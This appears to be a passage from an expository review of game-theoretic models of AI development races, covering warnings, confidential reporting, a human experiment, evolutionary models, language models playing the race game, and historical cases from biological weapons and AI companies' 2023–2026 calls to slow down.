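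When the total reward is no more than K_L, as in the first two rows, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody warns, because the rival would treat any warning as proof of an advanced project. Ding considers this equilibrium fragile, since laboratories that are not advanced have the most to gain from warning, and the rival should realise this.

The guarantee for unsubsidised warnings applies only when the sender receives no outside reward, including publicity or protection from legal penalties. A company that wins customers or investors by describing how powerful its system is may gain from a warning that makes everyone less safe. The guarantee also fails if precautions mainly protect the sender's own users while the rival's haste endangers other people.

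### Telling the defenders but not the rival

A laboratory could instead report dangerous findings to defenders in confidence. If this were the only channel and it never leaked, the rival would learn nothing and would not accelerate. With a reward of 1.5, both kinds of laboratory would report 30 per cent of their dangerous findings, compared with 18 per cent overall when they can only warn publicly. If confidential reports reached as many defenders as public warnings do, they would lower accident risk by 0.9 points per dangerous finding instead of 0.14.

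In practice a confidential report may reach fewer defenders, and laboratories can usually still choose to go public. Suppose that a confidential report lowers accident risk by only 2 points and that both channels earn the same subsidy. Public warnings are then worth slightly more to the sender, by 0.1. In the equilibrium with public warnings, the two channels together have these effects:

| | Subsidy of 1.2 | Subsidy of 2.2 |
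|---|---|---|
| Acceleration after a public warning, public channel only | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Acceleration after a public warning, both channels | 5% | 5% |
| Average change in accident risk, public channel only | −0.14 points | +0.23 points |
| Average change in accident risk, both channels | −0.73 points | −1.24 points |

Advanced laboratories can now report confidentially instead of staying silent. If the rival accelerated after more than 5 per cent of public warnings, all advanced laboratories would report confidentially. Only the other laboratories would then warn in public, so the rival would have no reason to respond. In equilibrium, about a third of the advanced laboratories that report do so confidentially, and the rival still believes there is a 50 per cent chance that a laboratory issuing a public warning is advanced.

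The subsidy did harm when laboratories could only speak publicly, but it makes accidents less likely now that they also have a non-public channel. It raises the value of both channels by the same amount, so advanced laboratories are no more willing to accept the rival's response to a public warning. The subsidy therefore increases the number of reports without making the rival accelerate more often.

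The advantage of a confidential report depends on keeping it secret from rivals. If a rival can infer the report from a sudden wave of security patches, or is one of the defenders who must be told, the report works much like a public warning. Confidential reporting also does little about dangers that defenders can reduce only with public support.

### When many actors become alarmed at once

The warnings in Ding's model come from one laboratory and reveal something about it, but concern can also spread through a whole industry, a government or the public. In *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)*, Guest (2023) defines a "risk awareness moment" as a point after which the relevant people are so concerned about extreme risks from AI that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. In the terms of race models, this is a moment of widespread alarm.

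Different measures require different people to be concerned. An agreement between laboratories might require only their leaders to be, while national regulation would require people in government and perhaps the public. Concern might come from an accident or a book, and it might build gradually. This makes the idea broader than a warning shot, the kind of limited disaster that Tan expects would not stop a race.

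Widespread alarm avoids two problems with a warning from a single laboratory. A book about the danger, for example, doesn't suggest that one competitor has pulled ahead. If everyone can see that everyone else is worried, each actor also has more reason to expect restraint from its rivals. That expectation can decide the outcome when both racing and restraint are equilibria.

But Guest also suggests that people may become alarmed because AI systems have started to look very powerful. They then learn about the benefits along with the risks, and some may decide that the benefits are worth the risks. The Careful/Fast game shows how this could cancel the effect of the alarm. With enmity of 0.6 and w of 0.8, two rivals that put the danger at 20 per cent both race. If an event raises their estimate to 35 per cent and changes nothing else, mutual care becomes an equilibrium. But if the event also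 convinces them that losing would be as bad as a disaster, enmity rises to 1. Mutual care then requires an estimate of at least 37.5 per cent, so both still race.

Guest gives other reasons why concern may not be enough. Countries may want an agreement but be unable to trust each other to keep it. Governments may also have too little time, because systems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe might come soon after systems powerful enough to alarm them. If AI progresses fast enough, the public may have no chance to change its mind.

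## What experiments and real races show

When people in a real race become alarmed, much else is usually changing too, so history rarely shows how much the danger itself restrains them. In an experiment, researchers can vary the danger and keep the rest of the race the same. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports such an experiment with pairs of volunteers recruited online.

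### People in a laboratory race

Each volunteer played one of two companies in a technology race. In every round, both companies simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also immediately earned 2.4 points against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, while Safe earned 1 and 0.6 respectively. The race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so nobody knew which round would be the last. When the race ended, the company that had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, or shared them in a tie.

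Only the winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The loser kept its points from each round, however often it had chosen Unsafe. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner that had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 per cent risk.

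The table gives a company's expected points in a race of average length, nine rounds, if neither side ever changes course.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe against always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Safe against always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

When the risk is 10 per cent, a company earns more by choosing Unsafe whatever its rival does, and two Unsafe companies earn slightly more than two Safe ones. At 60 and 90 per cent, each company does best by matching its rival. The higher risk makes the race a coordination game, as in the model of Abraham and colleagues.

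But companies can also switch between Safe and Unsafe. Against a rival that always plays Safe, a company can choose Unsafe once and Safe from then on, and win by half a step. Over nine rounds with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, the risk is only 10 per cent, and the expected payoff is 99 points instead of 59. Polborn's players are also tempted to be slightly less careful than their rivals.

Fernández Domingos and Han analysed the choices that 338 people made from the second round onwards. The last column below is the average share of Unsafe choices multiplied by the maximum risk.

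| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Setback risk for a winner with that share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 6% |
| 60% | 56% | 33% |
| 90% | 56% | 51% |

Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 10 to 60 per cent went with 8 percentage points fewer Unsafe choices, and raising it to 90 per cent brought no further reduction. The drop in Unsafe choices was far too small to offset the added risk, so a typical winner was much more likely to suffer a setback at the higher levels. Winners' true chances of a setback were probably higher still, because *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a reanalysis of the data by Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, found that winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. These players barely responded to the size of the risk, whereas racing drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer.

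Even the 8-point difference is uncertain. Fernández Domingos and Han originally planned to compare only the 60 and 90 per cent risk levels, and added the 10 per cent group after people behaved differently from what their model predicted. South Africans made up 69 per cent of that group but only 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. Once the analysis adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the effect of the risk level was too small to distinguish from chance.

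### Matching the rival

The rival's behaviour predicted players' choices much better than the maximum risk did. If the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high. In the same analysis, raising the maximum risk from 10 to 90 per cent lowered the odds by only about 17 per cent, and that drop could have been due to chance.

The paper's title stresses falling behind, but the evidence for this is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This association was only just statistically significant, and only when the analysis controlled for the player's first move. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, a larger lead was associated with slightly higher odds of choosing it again. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses, and they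 warn against reading the associations as cause and effect.

Before the race, each person showed their attitude to risk by picking one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. People who picked the riskier gambles were not detectably more likely to develop unsafely.

These results suggest that people treated the race partly as a coordination game and copied what they saw their rival do. The experiment doesn't show how much of the recklessness came from competition, because every participant had a rival. Some might have chosen Unsafe without one, since it paid more in every round. The paper's advice to reduce competitive pressure may be sound, but the experiment did not vary that pressure.

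The experiment also does not test whether people would hold back from a disaster that would strike their rival too, or how they would behave if they misjudged the danger. These two situations have caused most of the disagreement among theorists. The risk in the experiment was private, meaning that a setback took nothing from the rival and a player could avoid it by always choosing Safe. Players also knew the risk, because the instructions stated the maximum and the screen showed each player's current risk in every round. In the model of Choi and colleagues, private danger can restrain a firm whatever its rival does, which makes the weak response here more surprising. But people with a few pounds at stake may gamble more freely than a company that could go bankrupt.

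### How strategies spread by imitation

Most of the models so far assume that actors work out their best responses. Evolutionary game theory assumes only that they tend to copy whoever is doing well. In the race models that Han (2023) summarises in *Evolutionary game theory*, a population of perhaps 100 development teams starts with a mixture of strategies. Teams race against one another, and from time to time one team compares its payoff with another's. It switches to the other's strategy with probability

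1 / (1 + exp(−β × difference in payoff)),

where β measures how closely imitation follows success. Occasionally a team tries a strategy at random. Over many rounds of copying, the strategies that earn more spread.

Suppose that the final prize matters far more than any income along the way. An unsafe team works s times as fast as a safe one, but loses everything with probability d, the danger of the technology. If the prize counts as 1 and payoffs are measured per unit of time, two safe teams get 1/2 each and two unsafe teams get s(1 − d)/2 each. An unsafe team gets s(1 − d) against a safe one, which gets nothing. Two safe teams are better off than two unsafe ones when

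d > 1 − 1/s.

That is not enough for safety to spread. In a population split evenly between the two strategies, safe teams do better on average only when

d > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Below 33 per cent, unsafe development prevails and the teams gain from it. Between 33 and 78 per cent, it still prevails, although every team would do better if all were safe. Above 78 per cent, safe development prevails. The chance of disaster therefore rises with the danger and then falls sharply, as in the model of Stafford and colleagues, even though nobody in the population calculates an equilibrium.

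The pattern depends on how long the race lasts and who competes with whom. In very long races, income along the way matters more than the prize, and teams may be too careful about a mild danger. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) also places the teams on networks. Arranging them on a grid, where every team has the same number of competitors, makes little difference. When a few teams have far more connections than the rest, unsafe development becomes less common at almost every level of danger. This suggests that a regulator could achieve a lot by influencing those few teams.

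Fernández Domingos and Han built a similar model of their experiment. Its strategies include always playing Safe, always playing Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. Pham and colleagues report that when β is 2, so that imitation follows payoffs closely, the model predicts almost universal Unsafe play at maximum risks of 10 and 60 per cent and almost none at 90 per cent. Unsafe play showed no such drop among the people in the experiment.

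The model comes closest to their behaviour when β is only 0.01 and teams try random strategies more often. A team then copies a strategy that earns 50 points more only 62 per cent of the time, instead of almost always. If real competitors respond this loosely to payoffs, their behaviour would change gradually as risk rises, without the abrupt thresholds of the earlier models, and a very dangerous technology might still tempt many of them. But companies with analysts and billions at stake may calculate more carefully.

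### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same two-player game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 5 33 per cent.

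The models responded to danger very differently, which these averages don't show. The table compares five of the models with people and with the evolutionary model.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model (β = 2) | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
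| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The three Gemini models chose Unsafe less often as the risk rose, but the two OpenAI models did not. GPT-5-nano was cautious at every risk level, even the lowest, where Unsafe was more profitable. Claude Opus 5 came closest to making the most profitable choices, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Each figure for the five models in the table comes from only ten races, and most of these models are small, cheap versions, so the differences are weak evidence about AI systems in general.

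In another set of races, Pham and colleagues told each model how willing its company's executive was to take risks. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own attitudes to risk had made no such difference, but those were preferences measured beforehand rather than instructions. If companies let AI agents make decisions of this kind, the wording of the agents' instructions could influence those decisions more than how dangerous the technology is.

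A model may also choose badly because it has lost track of the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37 per cent of the time and the expected payoff 17 per cent of the time. In a separate set of 60 races, half the players received a card showing how each choice would immediately affect their points, progress and risk. Players with the card chose Unsafe 61 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for players without it. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that spelling out the risk made the players more careful.

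Adding competitors had no consistent effect either. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 per cent of the time in races with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 per cent. The payoffs also change with the number of players, so these figures cannot show whether a more crowded race is more dangerous.

### Biological weapons

Several states have developed biological weapons, but states have seldom used them in war. A common explanation is that a contagious disease may spread back to the attacker. When President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, he warned that such weapons had "potentially uncontrollable consequences". This danger was real, unlike the danger physicists feared in 1942, that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Japan spread plague and cholera in China during the Second World War and reportedly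 infected some of its own soldiers.

The explanation fits a race in which a disaster would harm both sides and decisiveness is low. Germ weapons work slowly, and their effects depend on the weather and the enemy's defences, so using them adds little to an army's chance of winning. In the Careful/Fast game with enmity of 0.6, if the faster side wins only 55 per cent of the time, mutual care is the only equilibrium once the danger exceeds about 6 per cent. That threshold rises to 47 per cent if the faster side wins 80 per cent of the time.

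But low military value could explain the restraint even if nobody feared contagion. Anthrax hardly ever spreads between people, so it threatens the attacker's own population much less than plague does. Yet the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all developed anthrax weapons and did not use them in war either. Fear of retaliation and moral revulsion probably played a part too.

The danger also did more to prevent use than development. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. The convention had no inspection system, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to sustain when rivals can hide their progress. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The programme continued, as Tan would expect after a limited disaster, but the government also hid the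 cause, so the public had no chance to demand a change.

### AI companies in 2023

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three companies released more capable models before the end of the year. Elon Musk signed a separate letter in March asking for a six-month pause, then announced his own AI company in July.

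Tan's suicide region would explain this, since racers there continue however bad the disaster would be. A coordination game in which nobody trusts the others to stop would also explain it, as would the Saviour's Trap, in which each company thinks it is the safest one to lead. But the signatories may have believed that the danger would come from later systems, so they had little reason to slow down in 2023. The statement included no probability or date and committed nobody to anything, and a sceptic could read it as publicity for a powerful product.

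All these explanations predict that the companies would keep racing, so the case can't be used to tell which model is right. But it is evidence against the hope that leaders will slow down once they publicly acknowledge a danger.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

Three years later, more of the people in the race were asking for restraint. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the speed of AI progress. They described "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone, as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*.

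The letter fits a coordination game as well as it fits the prisoner's dilemma named in the headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In either game, a company would refuse to slow down alone. Inspections might be enough to sustain an agreement in a coordination game, but a prisoner's dilemma would also require penalties.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. He proposed independent safety evaluations, common standards and global coordination, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Urges AI Industry To Slow Down*. Within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Endorsements are easy to make, and in a prisoner's dilemma they would change nothing, but they can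 matter in a coordination game because they change what each company expects of the others.

The White House accord signed that month did not limit the companies' speed. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Anthropic had listed its shares at a valuation of $1.3 trillion by 20 November, while the new safety rules in Congress and California were still proposals.

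At the end of November, Anthropic went further and announced that it had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pre-training is the first and longest stage of building a model. OpenAI echoed Anthropic's call for guardrails. In his second essay on the subject, Amodei also proposed a legal speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own development, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

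If Anthropic was in the lead, its delay fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which enough danger makes a leader slow down until its rivals catch up, even if they don't slow down themselves. If it was level with its rivals, the delay makes more sense as an attempt to show that it would hold back if they did. A delay of a month or two is too short to show which explanation is right. A company can also postpone an expensive project for ordinary reasons, such as cost or engineering problems.

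Fear of the technology had grown. Hashim and colleagues describe alarm at a report that AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's own research. But other pressures had grown too. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the US government had spent two months restricting new models. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. Companies that expect limits anyway may prefer rules that also bind their rivals. Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita's model predicts the same preference among firms in a race.

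Public pressure was rising too. A few days before Amodei's September appeal, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics' concern that the proposed government intervention might mainly protect the profits of the leading companies. A leading company could ask for a limit on the pace of AI development to keep its lead or because it feared a catastrophe, but only the fear of catastrophe would give it a reason to stay slow while a rival overtook it.
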